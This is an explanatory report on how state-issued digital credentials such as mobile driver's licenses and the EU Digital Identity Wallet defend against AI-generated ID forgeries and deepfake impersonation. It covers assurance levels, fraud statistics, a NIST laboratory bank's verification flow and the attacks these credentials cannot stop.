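# State-issued digital identity as a defense against AI impersonation in Europe and the United States

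## What a state-issued digital identity is

A state-issued digital identity is an official record of who a person is, in a form that a computer can check. European governments have offered such identities for years, on chip cards and through login services. In the newer version, the authority that issues a driver's license or national identity document puts the same data in a file, signs it digitally and sends it to an app on the owner's phone. US states call theirs a mobile driver's license (mDL), a name that also covers state ID cards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) makes member states responsible for providing a European Digital Identity Wallet, or EU wallet, which holds data of this kind.

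Many online services check a customer's identity by asking for a photo of an identity card and a selfie. Interest in state-issued digital credentials as a defense against AI comes from the weakness of that check. Choong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Identities*, a draft guide for banks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that generative AI now produces license images realistic enough to pass document-scanning tools, and that deepfakes (synthetic pictures or video of a face) can defeat the selfie comparison. They quote a white paper in which three American industry bodies, including the bankers' association, say that government-issued digital credentials, "if available", have a crucial role against deepfake attacks.

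### Issuer, holder, wallet and relying party

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* defines a verifiable digital credential, or "digital credential" for short, as a data structure with information about an individual, a digital signature from the source of that information, a cryptographic tie to a device, and an activation factor. The activation factor unlocks the credential and can be a PIN, a password, a face, or a fingerprint. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, issued the text jointly with the staffs of four bank regulators.

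Suppose a woman in California opens a bank account on her phone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which checked her papers and signed the data now on her phone, is the issuer. She is the holder, and the app that stores the credential and presents it on request is the wallet. The bank, which asks for the credential and acts on what it receives, is the relying party. Technical documents often add a verifier, the software that checks the credential for the relying party. Choong and colleagues note that the bank may run this software on its own systems.

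Terms vary between documents. In the main volume of its guidelines for online services, NIST (2025) calls the signed data an "attribute bundle" because it already uses "credential" for something else. Some standards also use "holder" to mean the wallet, not the person.

Both mDLs and the EU wallet support selective disclosure, which lets the holder share only part of the record. A shop can learn that a buyer is over 18 without learning the buyer's name or address. The OECD's *G7 Mapping Exercise of Digital Identity Approaches* (2024) defines digital identity broadly enough to cover this case, as electronic attributes or credentials that prove some feature of a user and, only when necessary, uniquely identify that user.

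### Proofing and authentication

Identity proofing is establishing that a person is who she says she is, as a bank must do when she applies to open an account. When she later unlocks the banking app with her fingerprint, the bank only has to confirm that she is the customer it already enrolled, which is called authentication.

*Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST's companion volume on proofing (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), divides the process into three steps. Resolution picks out one person, such as the right Maria Garcia among several hundred. Validation establishes that her documents are genuine and the data in them correct. An AI-made image of an ID card is meant to defeat this step. Verification establishes that the applicant is the person to whom the issuer gave those documents, and it is the step that deepfaked selfies target.

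Authentication relies on three types of factors: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a device containing a secret key; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. NIST does not accept answers to personal questions as a secret, and it does not allow a face or fingerprint to be the only factor, because faces and fingerprints are not secret.

The distinction matters for fraud because authentication does not correct mistakes made in proofing. A criminal who opens an account in someone else's name can then log in with valid factors for as long as the account exists.

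A digital credential can serve at both moments. Choong and colleagues tried this with a fictitious bank built in a laboratory. An applicant presents an mDL to open an account. Once the bank approves the application, she presents the mDL again to set up online access and registers a passkey, a cryptographic key on her device that replaces a password. She then uses the passkey for ordinary logins, and the bank asks for the mDL again only before a high-risk transaction. The build did not include getting the mDL onto the applicant's phone.

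### Why a photo of a card proves little

A plastic card's security features are meant to be checked by someone holding it. A clerk can tilt the card to see the hologram move, feel the raised lettering and examine the microprint. Choong and colleagues point out that these features offer far less assurance when software checks a photo of the card. The software has only the image, which could have been made without a real card. Older substitutes also have problems, because answers to personal-history questions are often in public records and data brokers' files can be outdated or incomplete.

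A verifier checks a signed credential by calculation instead of judging appearance. The issuer signs the data with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a change to a single character without contacting the issuer. The wallet also proves that it holds a key bound to the phone, so a copied file is useless on another device. If the phone goes missing, the issuer can revoke the credential remotely. A better image generator doesn't help an attacker pass the signature check, because no picture contains the issuer's signature. An attacker can still try to steal a signing key, take over the phone and its PIN, talk the holder into using the credential, or persuade the issuer to put a real credential on the wrong phone.

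NIST's proofing rules (Temoshok et al.) reflect the difference. They grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. Security printing and holograms can satisfy the security-feature requirement for "strong". To count as "superior", evidence must carry data that a relying party can validate through the issuer's digital signature, and the issuer must also have enrolled the person in an attended session.

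### Three forms already in use

Governments and banks ran digital identity systems well before phone wallets arrived. The older European systems use either a chip card or a login. A chip card stores a secret key in hardware, and the owner unlocks it with a PIN. In a login system, a website such as a tax portal redirects the user to an identity provider, which authenticates her and vouches for her to the website. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (Sitouah, Esposito and Bruschi, 2026) lists the drawbacks of relying on a provider, which becomes a single point of failure, may misuse personal data, and can cut a user off from services. Use across borders was also uneven. The EU's 2014 law on electronic identification, eIDAS, let member states register their national schemes for recognition elsewhere in the Union, but only 15 had done so by 2020.

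In Sweden, banks built the electronic identity that most people use. BankID has 8.8 million users, according to *I morgon kommer nytt alternativ till Bank-id* (Habbe, 2026), and people use it daily for government portals, banking and signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden's BankID breached by hacker group as govt prepares e-ID launch*. The country's largest private banks own the company that manages it. *Governing Identification* (2025), a Swedish study of that ownership, acknowledges that private control may explain BankID's success but raises questions about what a near-monopoly means for privacy and national cybersecurity. The Swedish state has in effect been relying on an identity that it does not issue. EU law requires every member state to provide an electronic identity at the highest level of trust, and the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) noted that Sweden had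 none.

Sweden's remedy shows that the older form is still in use. On 1 December 2026 the police began taking applications for SverigeID, a state electronic identity. Applicants must appear in person, the identity stays linked to a physical card, and users activate it through an app (Teige, 2026, *Sweden Adds a State Digital ID*). At launch, it worked only for logging in to the police's own portal.

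Wallet credentials differ from both because the holder carries the signed record and presents it directly, so she can log in to a website without going through an identity provider each time. Under the 2024 regulation, a member state may provide the EU wallet itself, mandate someone else to do so, or recognize a wallet that a third party developed independently. However, the regulation's preamble reserves to national authorities the ability to establish with high confidence who a person is. Under the preamble, wallets are also expected to build on the electronic identities that countries already have, and Biometric Update's *Sweden approves Sverige-ID as government-backed digital identity option* reports that the new Swedish identity will support the EU wallet. A wallet credential may therefore be only as sound as the older identity that its holder used to obtain it.

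### Assurance levels

A level of assurance is a grade for how confident a service can be in a claimed identity. The EU has three levels (low, substantial and high), and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets out the requirements for each. A single EU level covers the whole life of an electronic identity, from enrollment to daily use. NIST instead grades identity proofing with identity assurance levels (IAL1 to IAL3) and has separate scales for authentication and for logins through an identity provider. With separate scales, a service can require strong authentication without asking for a real name, which suits a pseudonymous account.

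| | EU: establishing identity | EU: using the identity | US: identity proofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Low: the issuer may assume that the applicant's evidence is genuine | One factor; resists attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability | IAL1: the provider checks core details, such as name and birth date, against credible sources; aimed at mass automated enrollment |
| Middle | Substantial: the issuer checks the evidence and guards against lost or stolen documents | Two factors of different types; resists moderate attackers | IAL2: more evidence and stricter checks that it belongs to the applicant, remotely or on site; aimed at basic forgery and stolen documents |
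| Highest | High: the issuer also compares a physical feature, such as the face, with an authoritative source | Protection against copying and tampering; resists highly capable attackers | IAL3: a trained agent deals directly with the applicant on site and collects a biometric; aimed at advanced forgery |

The EU columns are slightly simplified, because the Commission also lets an issuer rely on equivalent earlier checks or on an electronic identity the applicant already holds at the same level.

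The OECD matched the European and American levels this way in 2024, but they correspond only roughly. It used the previous edition of NIST's guidelines and found that no G7 member required identity evidence at the lowest level. NIST has since rebuilt IAL1 to require real checks and added a "no identity proofing" category below it, so an IAL1 rating from before July 2025 means much less than one issued under the current rules. The rules for the top levels also differ. NIST explicitly requires IAL3 proofing to happen on site. The Commission's text for level high requires the physical comparison but does not specify where it must take place, although the OECD and Sitouah and colleagues both read the level as including a face-to-face step.

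EU certification rules require every EU wallet to meet assurance level "high". American mDLs are not yet as uniform, and Choong and colleagues list a more consistent issuance process across states among the things banks need before they can rely on them. In both places, the levels rank procedures and don't measure fraud rates, so a high level is not evidence that impostors have become rarer.

### What a decision-maker has to settle

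Accepting these credentials is often optional. FinCEN and other US agencies tell banks that the customer identification rule neither requires nor prohibits it. Anyone deciding whether to issue, accept, fund or regulate the credentials as a defense against AI impersonation first has to ask which attacks involve an identity check at all. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to beg a grandparent for money never faces one. For attacks that do involve a check, the next questions are what the online check proves and what it leaves unproven. It also matters how the issuer makes sure the credential goes to the right person's phone, because a credential issued to the wrong person still carries a valid signature.

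The report then covers who must issue the credential and who must accept it, under the EU's shared law and under the differing programs of US states. It also covers whether fraud has fallen where people use such credentials, and whether anyone could tell if it had. The last questions are about drawbacks, including whether the issuer or the companies that receive the data can track a person from one use to the next, and what happens to people who have no suitable phone or no identity papers.

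Two more questions concern conditions that no single issuer or bank controls. The first is where attackers will go while some states, banks and websites accept the credential and others still accept a photo of an ID card. The second is how a relying party can know that the person behind the credential authorized what an AI agent is doing on their behalf.

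## Which impersonation attacks an identity check can stop

Whether a digital credential can help against AI impersonation depends largely on whether the impersonator deceives an institution or a person. A bank that opens an account after accepting an AI-generated license image has run an identity check that failed, and a better check could have caught the fake. When a man wires money because he heard his daughter's cloned voice, nobody has checked the caller's identity, and his bank has correctly recognized him as its customer.

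FinCEN (2024) drew a similar distinction in an alert to banks about deepfakes. The alert describes criminals who alter or generate images of licenses and passports to get past a bank's customer checks, and others who use fake voices and video on the bank's customers and employees.

### Attacks that fool an institution

Jeremy Grant, who coordinates an American industry group on digital identity, describes a typical case in IT Brew's *Is a mobile driver's license the answer to deepfake attacks?* The criminal steals a driver's license, uses an AI tool to put his own face on the image, and applies for a credit card in the owner's name. When the card company asks for a photo of the license, he uses an injection attack, which feeds the altered image into the app in place of the live camera signal. When the company then asks for a selfie, he can send a real one, because his face now matches the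 license. A liveness check would not catch him at that point, since he is physically in front of the camera. An attacker who leaves the license photo alone must instead fake the owner's face for the selfie.

An mDL would stop either attacker, because neither has the signed data or the key on the owner's phone. Grant's group, the Better Identity Coalition, makes this argument to US financial regulators in *Comments on R-1885 and RIN 7100-AH1* (2026), and concedes that some attacks remain possible if an attacker gets the phone. Some of the coalition's 20 members sell identity products, so it has an interest in the argument, but the claim follows from how digital signatures work.

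The same reasoning applies to synthetic identities, in which a criminal combines real and invented personal data to create a person who does not exist. No motor vehicle agency will have signed a record for that person unless the criminal deceived the agency first.

An identity check can stop some account takeovers but not others. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records about 4,700 takeover complaints and $359.7 million in losses, including cases that did not involve AI. A related FBI public warning describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff, so the customer may be fooled before the bank is. If the bank requires a digital credential before it resets a password or releases a large transfer, a criminal who has only the password can't do either, but one who is still on the phone with the customer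 can try to talk her into approving the request.

The FBI describes video interviews in which a fake job applicant's lips do not match the voice, and notes that the applicant usually wants access to the company's network. A job interview doesn't verify identity. An employer who asked for a digital credential before granting access could catch an invented or stolen identity, but not one that a real person had willingly lent. Banks face a similar problem with "money mules", who move funds for others. A willing mule passes any identity check because the identity is genuine. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, an analysis of reports that financial institutions filed in 2021, identifies about 154,000 reports of suspected laundering through third parties, including mules.

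### How good AI-made documents are

NIST's draft guide for banks warns that AI-made ID images can pass document-scanning tools. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found such images less convincing than this warning suggests. Vinogradov tested publicly available image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano-Banana, and inspected the results as a document examiner would.

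In the first test, the models had to create a whole document from a written description. They produced garbled text and malformed hands, and several put bears on California licenses. The later tests were closer to what a forger would do. Vinogradov gave the models a clean document template and had them place it in a realistic scene, swap the portrait or add text. The results looked plausible at first glance, but up close, the models had smoothed away security patterns, distorted small letters and made microprint unreadable, sometimes outside the area they were supposed to edit. The new portraits looked like digital photos instead of laser engraving or inkjet print. Vinogradov concludes that such tools, used without modification, pose a limited threat of producing forgeries that look fully authentic.

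That conclusion rests on one person's judgment of selected examples. The study gives no error rate, and Vinogradov did not submit the images to a working verification system. The tests date from January 2026 at the latest and include much older models, so they may understate what current tools can do. Vinogradov also acknowledges that blur, compression and low resolution hide the details an examiner needs, and a forger can choose to send a poor-quality photo.

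The study and NIST's warning are compatible, because a forgery that would fail forensic examination can still get through a bank's app. FinCEN found that criminals had opened accounts with identities suspected to be AI-made. Vinogradov cites real cases in which manipulated documents passed, and infers that some platforms mostly check general appearance.

AI may also play a smaller role in fake IDs than the publicity suggests. OnlyFake and VerifTools are underground services that sell images of fake IDs, and OnlyFake advertises its "neural networks". Vinogradov thinks both rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing. Software that looks for traces of AI could miss a forgery made in Photoshop, but a signature check rejects forgeries made either way.

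### Attacks that fool a person

Vinogradov recounts a 2019 case in which criminals used AI software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $243,000. In the best-known later case, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfaked chief financial officer. The impersonation took place on the call, where nobody checked identities. An identity check on the worker would have made no difference, because the worker was the person the bank expected.

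In other authorized payment scams, the real account holder also makes the payment, but the scammer doesn't need to imitate a colleague's face. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, some of the costliest impersonations start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and the scammer then persuades people to move money to "protect" it. The FBI describes investment scams that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and executives, and AI-written conversations with thousands of targets at once.

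| Attack | Does an identity check take place? | Would a digital credential change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| **An institution is fooled** | | |
| AI-made or altered ID image | Yes, at account opening | Yes, if the institution stops accepting photos |
| Deepfake selfie or injected video | Yes, at account opening or recovery | Mostly; the attacker also needs the holder's phone and a way to unlock it |
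| Synthetic identity | Yes, at account opening | Yes, unless the issuer has enrolled the invented person |
| Account takeover | Yes, at login or password reset | Partly; a criminal may talk the customer into approving |
| Fake job applicant | Not in the interview; possibly at hiring | Partly; a real person can lend an identity |
| **A person is fooled** | | |
| Cloned voice of a relative | No | No |
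| Fake executive on a video call | Only of the employee who pays | No, unless the company also checks the executive |
| Fake official or bank employee | Only of the customer who pays | No |
| Fake celebrity or investment adviser | Only of the customer who pays | No |

Digital credentials could still affect the lower half of the table indirectly. FinCEN found that criminals used accounts opened with suspected AI-made identities to collect and launder money from other frauds, including authorized payment scams. Stricter checks at account opening would make such accounts harder to get. But scammers can also recruit money mules with genuine identities or ask for cryptocurrency. About three-quarters of the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 data were linked to cryptocurrency.

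### Could callers prove themselves to each other?

Under one proposal, a caller would present a credential from their digital wallet during the conversation, and the other person's phone would verify it, much as a bank would.

To verify a phone call from a relative, both people would need a digital identity wallet, and the receiving phone would also need software that can request and check a credential. The request must be tied to that call. Otherwise, a criminal could pass it to the real relative in a separate conversation and send back the response. Even a valid response proves only that someone unlocked the relative's phone, not that the same person is speaking on the call.

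The credential also lacks facts that some checks need. A driver's license can establish that a caller is named Maria Garcia, but not that she is the listener's sister or a company's finance chief. The company would have to issue a second credential for her role. When a caller claims to be an official, the listener needs to know whether the call comes from the agency, and a state ID in the caller's own name does not show that.

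People's habits may be the hardest problem for an identity check to overcome. A scammer posing as a grandson can say he has lost his phone, which explains both the unfamiliar number and the missing credential. The check protects only people who treat a missing credential as a reason to stop, and it is hard to expect that of them while many honest callers have none. People who get used to presenting credentials during calls may also present them to a scammer who claims to be from their bank.

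The EU's 2024 regulation requires EU wallets to let a user authenticate another person's wallet and exchange identity data with it. For callers to verify each other this way, the exchange would still need to be built into phone and video calls. In the United States, NIST's laboratory bank and the Better Identity Coalition's proposals both concern institutions checking their customers, so no comparable official project supports verification between two callers.

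People who already know each other have simpler options. A relative can hang up and call back on a saved number, or ask for a word the family agreed on. A company can require the executive to approve a large payment in its own system, using the executive's usual login. A bank can confirm in its app that it is calling. None of these requires a state-issued credential, so all of them can start before most of the population has one.

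### What the official figures count

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364 such complaints, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Fraud against businesses through fake or hijacked email accounts made up about $30 million, employment scams, including fake job applicants, made up almost $13 million, and "distress" calls that imitate a loved one made up just over $5 million. Identity theft accounted for only $1.6 million. The FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to about $95 million less than the AI-related total.

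These numbers suggest that individuals suffer more of the damage than institutions, but the imbalance is probably smaller than they indicate. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it contains information about AI, and the FBI notes that many victims of investment fraud do not realize how far AI was involved. A bank that loses money on an account opened with a fake ID may never file a complaint with the center or learn that the ID was made with AI.

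The pattern is similar in the FTC's data on fraud in general. Reported losses to imposter scams were $3.5 billion in 2025, including nearly $1 billion to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, gives a total of $15.9 billion for all fraud, half of it from investment scams. These figures do not separate AI from other methods. The FTC's database also includes FBI complaints, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

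FinCEN's newest related figure is $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams*, 2026). It comes from 33,904 reports that financial institutions filed between September 2023 and December 2025 (Crowdfund Insider, *FinCEN Links $12.7B in Reports to International Crypto Asset Fraud*, 2026). The figure measures suspicious activity rather than confirmed losses.

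The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank count the fraudulent payments that the industry reports, again without separating out fraud that used AI. The total was €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion the year before (EBA, 2025). According to the ECB, the criminal issues the payment order in most card fraud, often with stolen card details. But more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers involved manipulation of the payer, and customers bore about 85 percent of transfer losses (Payment Expert, 2025).

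Since 2020, EU rules have required a stronger identity check, two-factor authentication, for many payments. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that the rule helped reduce the fraud it was designed to prevent, especially on cards, while scams that manipulate the payer grew. A digital credential would probably have the same limit, since it too confirms who is paying, not whether someone has deceived them.

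FinCEN linked $212 billion in suspicious activity to identity in 2021, and the Better Identity Coalition cites a later FinCEN figure of $394 billion for 2023. The 2021 figure is easy to misuse because it doesn't measure total losses or AI fraud specifically. It includes attempted payments that never went through, money counted both entering and leaving an account, and filers' errors. It also covers much more than impersonation. FinCEN attributes $48 billion to insiders and others who misused authorized access, and only $182 million to synthetic identities, though one report can be counted under several headings.

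Vendors' percentages are even weaker evidence. ABA Banking Journal's *Deepfake detection efforts foiling fraudsters* (2026) reports that LexisNexis, which sells fraud-detection services, estimates that 85 percent of identity fraud cases use generative AI. In the FBI's data, 460 of 31,675 identity theft complaints (about 1.5 percent) mention AI. The FBI's share is surely too low, because victims rarely see how a criminal forged a document. But vendors can seldom see this either, and they benefit from reporting a high number.

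The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) extrapolates $6.3 billion in AI-enabled fraud from the FBI's figure of $893 million. That is a multiple of about seven, the same as between the group's overall estimate and the FBI's overall total. Some fraud does go unreported, but nobody has shown that AI fraud is underreported at the same rate as other online crime. Consultancies' forecasts of losses apply an assumed growth rate to a similarly uncertain starting figure.

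### How much loss a credential could avoid

A rough formula helps connect these figures to a decision:

Losses avoided = total loss × share that passes through an identity check × share of people holding the credential × effectiveness of the check

Suppose AI impersonation costs a country $1 billion a year. Suppose also that 5 percent of the loss comes from attacks that have to beat an identity check, 30 percent of people hold a digital credential, and the check stops 80 percent of the attacks it is applied to. The credential would then prevent $12 million in losses a year. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

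| Scenario | Share through a check | Share holding the credential | Effectiveness | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 30% | 80% | $12 million |
| Everyone holds the credential | 5% | 100% | 80% | $40 million |
| Everyone holds it and the check never fails | 5% | 100% | 100% | $50 million |
| Half the loss passes through a check | 50% | 30% | 80% | $120 million |

The share that passes through an identity check matters most, because it sets a limit that neither wider adoption nor better technology can raise. If that share is 5 percent, giving everyone a perfect credential would still leave $950 million unaffected.

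The FBI's data give some idea of the share of AI-related losses that identity checks could realistically prevent. An impostor most plausibly faced a check in cases of identity theft, card and check fraud, SIM swaps (hijacked phone numbers) and employment scams. Together these categories make up just under 2 percent of AI-related losses, or about 4 percent if every personal data breach is included. The true share could be well above 5 percent because banks' own losses are largely missing from the data. A government considering a national program would want to know the true share before any other figure.

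For a bank that looks only at fraud in newly opened accounts, the first factor is close to 100 percent, because nearly all of that loss passes through an identity check. With the same 30 percent adoption and 80 percent effectiveness, the credential would avoid 24 percent of the loss. Adoption is now the main constraint. The credential can therefore be a good investment for a bank's account-opening team even if it does little to reduce scams across a country.

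The formula can overstate the share of losses the credential covers because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that holders suffer the same losses as everyone else. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million in AI-related losses to the FBI, about 39 percent of the total, so if older people adopt the credential more slowly, it will cover a smaller share of losses than the share of people who hold it. The second assumption is that the bank requires the credential from customers who have one. If the bank still accepts a license photo from anyone who claims to have no mDL, an impostor can send the photo and avoid the credential check.

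## Checking a digital credential online, step by step

How well a credential check works depends on what the bank's software can verify and what it must assume. Choong and colleagues built a fictitious bank with mostly commercial software and test mDLs from California and Maryland, and documented the whole exchange. The steps below follow their draft of March 2026. In November, NIST replaced it with a second draft, which is open for comment until 20 December. According to NIST's *Updated Draft Guidelines* (2026), the new text adds guidance on revocation, quantum risk, and customers who use the same phone to visit the bank's website and hold the credential.

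### Opening an account

Suppose Maria Garcia applies for a bank account on her laptop and keeps her mDL on her phone. The bank sends a six-digit code to her email address and another to her phone number. She types both codes into the form, along with her Social Security number, which the mDL can't supply. The bank then starts the credential check.

1. The bank's verifier prepares a request. It lists the attributes the bank needs, such as name, birth date, address and license number, and it includes a fresh random number (a "nonce").
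2. The browser shows a QR code, which Maria scans with her phone. The laptop and the phone set up a secure connection and confirm that they are close to each other. Maria sees which website is asking and what it wants to know.
3. She unlocks the mDL with a PIN or a biometric, depending on the wallet, and agrees to share the data.
4. The wallet sends the attributes along with the record that the state signed. It also uses the secret key on her phone to sign data that include the random number and the website's address (its "web origin"). This is the device signature.
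5. The verifier checks the state's signature with the state's public key. In the lab, it got the public keys from a service that the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators runs, so the bank did not have to collect them from each state.
6. The verifier checks the device signature, the random number, the web origin and whether the credential is still valid. If everything is in order, it passes the attributes to the bank's identity system.

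Maria confirms that the data are correct and submits the application. The bank then checks her name, birth date and Social Security number against official records. The lab used a mock-up of the Social Security Administration's service for this step.

Each of the verifier's checks stops a different kind of attack:

| What the verifier checks | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| The issuer's signature | Invented or altered data |
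| The device signature | A credential copied to another phone |
| The random number | A recording of an earlier presentation |
| The web origin | A presentation that the holder made to a different website |
| Validity dates and revocation | An expired or withdrawn credential |

The distance check in step 2 is meant to stop an attack that these other checks would miss. A criminal could start an application in Maria's name on his own laptop, copy the bank's QR code onto a fake website, and get her to scan it there. The random number and the web origin would both be right, because her phone would be answering a real request from the real bank. The distance check uses a protocol from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The phone sends out a short-range Bluetooth signal that the computer making the request must pick up, and the criminal's laptop is too far away to receive it.

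### Passkeys and risky transfers

Some applicants get an answer immediately and can set up online access in the same browser session. If the bank takes a day or two, it emails Maria a one-time link and must then confirm that the person who clicks it is the person who applied. She presents her mDL again, this time sharing only the license number and the name of the issuing authority. The bank turned those two items into an identifier when she applied, and it now checks that they match that identifier.

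Maria's device then creates a passkey, a pair of matching keys. The bank stores the public key, and the private key stays with Maria. When she logs in, she unlocks her device with a biometric or a PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign a fresh challenge from the bank. The passkey works only on the bank's own website, so a lookalike site cannot use it.

Choong and colleagues decided against using the mDL for every login because the bank would receive the customer's license number each time, and customers would get used to showing an identity document.

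When Maria requests a transfer above the bank's risk threshold, the bank holds it until she presents her mDL again, even though she has already logged in with her passkey. A criminal who found her laptop logged in could not complete this step without her phone. Choong and colleagues advise banks to treat the result of the mDL check as one signal among several.

### Sharing one attribute and hiding the rest

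Credential formats allow selective disclosure by having the issuer sign a list of hashes instead of the attributes themselves. If the state signed Maria's whole record as one block, removing her address would invalidate the signature.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that software computes from data. Anyone can compute it, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. For each attribute, the issuer also generates a random value, called a salt, and includes it in the calculation:

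hash = H(salt, attribute name, attribute value)

The example credential below has three attributes. Its salts and hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones. H stands for a standard hash function such as SHA-256.

| Attribute | Value | Salt | Hash on the signed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family name | Garcia | 7F3A | 91C2 |
| Birth date | 12 April 1990 | B20E | 4D7B |
| Over 18 | Yes | 55D1 | E08F |

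The issuer signs the list 91C2, 4D7B, E08F, together with the public key of Maria's phone and the credential's start and expiry dates. The phone receives the signed list, the three attributes and their salts.

Now an online wine shop asks whether Maria is over 18. Her wallet sends the signed list, the words "over 18: yes" and the salt 55D1. The shop's verifier checks the issuer's signature on the list. It then computes the hash of the salt and the attribute, gets E08F, and finds that hash on the list. If the issuer had recorded "no" and Maria had changed it to "yes", the verifier would have computed a hash that was not on the list, and she could not have added it without invalidating the signature.

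The shop also receives the hashes of Maria's name and birth date, but the salts keep it from guessing either one. A century has only about 36,500 days, so without a salt the shop could hash every possible birth date in well under a second and see which one matched 4D7B. An mDL salt is at least 128 bits long, which gives each date about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, far too many to try.

This method hides attributes, but two shops can still compare records and find that they served the same customer, because the list, the issuer's signature and the phone's public key look the same each time a wallet presents the same copy of the credential. Designers hope to prevent this with single-use copies or with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else.

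Selective disclosure also protects Maria's privacy less at a bank than at a wine shop. US rules require a bank to collect a customer's name, birth date, address and taxpayer number, so she has to share most of what identifies her. She can still withhold details such as her height and eye color.

### The standards behind the exchange

Five technical standards come up repeatedly in discussions of these credentials, and they do different jobs:

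| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 18013-5 | Defines the mDL's data format, called mdoc, and how a holder presents it in person |
| ISO/IEC 18013-7 | Extends the mDL standard to presentation over the internet |
| SD-JWT | Offers an alternative format, which applies the salted-hash method to the text-based tokens that web software already uses |
| OpenID4VP | Sets the rules for how a relying party asks for a credential and how the wallet answers, in either format |
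| Digital Credentials API | Lets a website pass its request to a wallet through the browser and the phone's operating system |

The laboratory bank requested an mDL in the mdoc format, using OpenID4VP over the Digital Credentials API. Choong and colleagues chose the API partly for security. Without it, a website opens a wallet through a special kind of link, much as clicking an email address opens a mail program. A malicious app can register to handle the same kind of link and intercept the request. With the API, the browser and operating system handle the exchange and enforce the distance check.

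A bank that copies the lab's design will not be able to accept every mDL, because Apple Wallet supports a different online protocol. The lab left that protocol, set out in an annex to ISO/IEC 18013-7, for its next project. Choong and colleagues complain that such fragmentation makes work harder for relying parties, and they urge standards bodies to consolidate. A smaller barrier, the charge for reading the ISO documents, may soon be removed. Burt (2026), in *Key digital identity players partner to make ISO/IEC mDL, credential standards free*, reports a partnership to make them free to read.

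### Why a generative model can't fake a presentation

An image generator can imitate the look of a genuine license, but it can't forge a digital signature by producing something similar, because verification rejects a signature that is even slightly wrong. Issuers generally sign mDLs with elliptic-curve cryptography. A valid signature is a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation involving the signed data and the issuer's public key. Someone with the private key can compute it at once. Anyone else, using the best published methods against keys of the usual size, would need on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can perform. Training on millions of genuine signatures doesn't help, because cryptographers design these schemes so that old signatures give no usable information about how to make a new one.

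A criminal would therefore need the issuer's private key to invent a customer, or the use of the private key on Maria's phone to present her credential. Replaying a recording of one of her presentations wouldn't work, because the next request will contain a different random number.

### What can still go wrong

A thief who steals Maria's locked phone can't use her mDL without unlocking the phone. Some wallets require a biometric tied to the credential, while others accept whatever unlocks the phone. With the second kind, a husband whose face is registered on his wife's phone could present her mDL, and so could a child who knows the PIN.

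Choong and colleagues accept this risk because each such case involves one phone and one credential, whereas a criminal with AI-made license images can attack many customers remotely. Their argument is sound for a bank that wants to reduce its total fraud, but it is little help to someone whose abusive partner knows her PIN. Revoking the credential can limit the damage from a lost or stolen phone, but only after the owner notices and the issuer acts.

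Malware on the phone is harder to assess. A well-designed wallet keeps its private key in a separate, protected part of the phone's hardware, which can sign data but does not release the key. A malicious app therefore shouldn't be able to copy the credential to another phone, but it might still try to make the phone sign something without Maria's agreement. The recommended defense is to have that hardware check the PIN or biometric before it signs, and banks have to rely on wallet makers to build this properly.

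A criminal can also set up a fake relying party, such as a website that poses as a lender and asks for an mDL. The web-origin check prevents the site from passing Maria's response on to her real bank, but the criminal keeps her name, address, birth date and license number, along with a state signature that proves they are accurate. He can use these details wherever a company still accepts typed-in information or a photo of a license. Choong and colleagues say that technical defenses are limited for now because few programs register or certify verifiers. They rely instead on user education and on wallets that make it easy to cancel.

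Those defenses depend on people understanding the prompts on their phones, and a small usability test gives some reason to doubt that they will. Twelve NIST employees tried the laboratory bank. They thought the mDL was fast and more secure than uploading a document, but the wallets used different words for the same action, and some participants had to guess what a prompt meant. Some QR codes expired before people had finished, and they wondered whether the new code meant they had to start again. If some NIST staff struggle with the prompts, members of the public will probably find it harder to spot a suspicious one.

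The biggest remaining gap is that the checks still pass when someone tricks or forces the holder into cooperating. A scammer could call Maria, direct her to her bank's real website and talk her through each step, or someone could stand next to her and threaten her. In both cases the phone is near the right computer, the website is genuine and the signatures are valid. Choong and colleagues say that the distance check does not protect a rightful holder who is coerced into presenting the credential. It would probably also fail if a scammer had persuaded Maria to install remote-control software on her laptop, because the laptop and the phone would still be in the same room while he operated the laptop from elsewhere.

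Criminals can also attack the bank's systems after the credential check. In the lab, the core banking system never examines the mDL. It receives a message from the bank's identity system, which relies on the verifier. Both the identity system and the verifier run as outside cloud services. A criminal who took over the identity system could report a successful check that never happened. Choong and colleagues recommend that these systems sign the messages they send each other and make them expire quickly. They add that banks with enough resources increasingly prefer to run all the parts on infrastructure they control.

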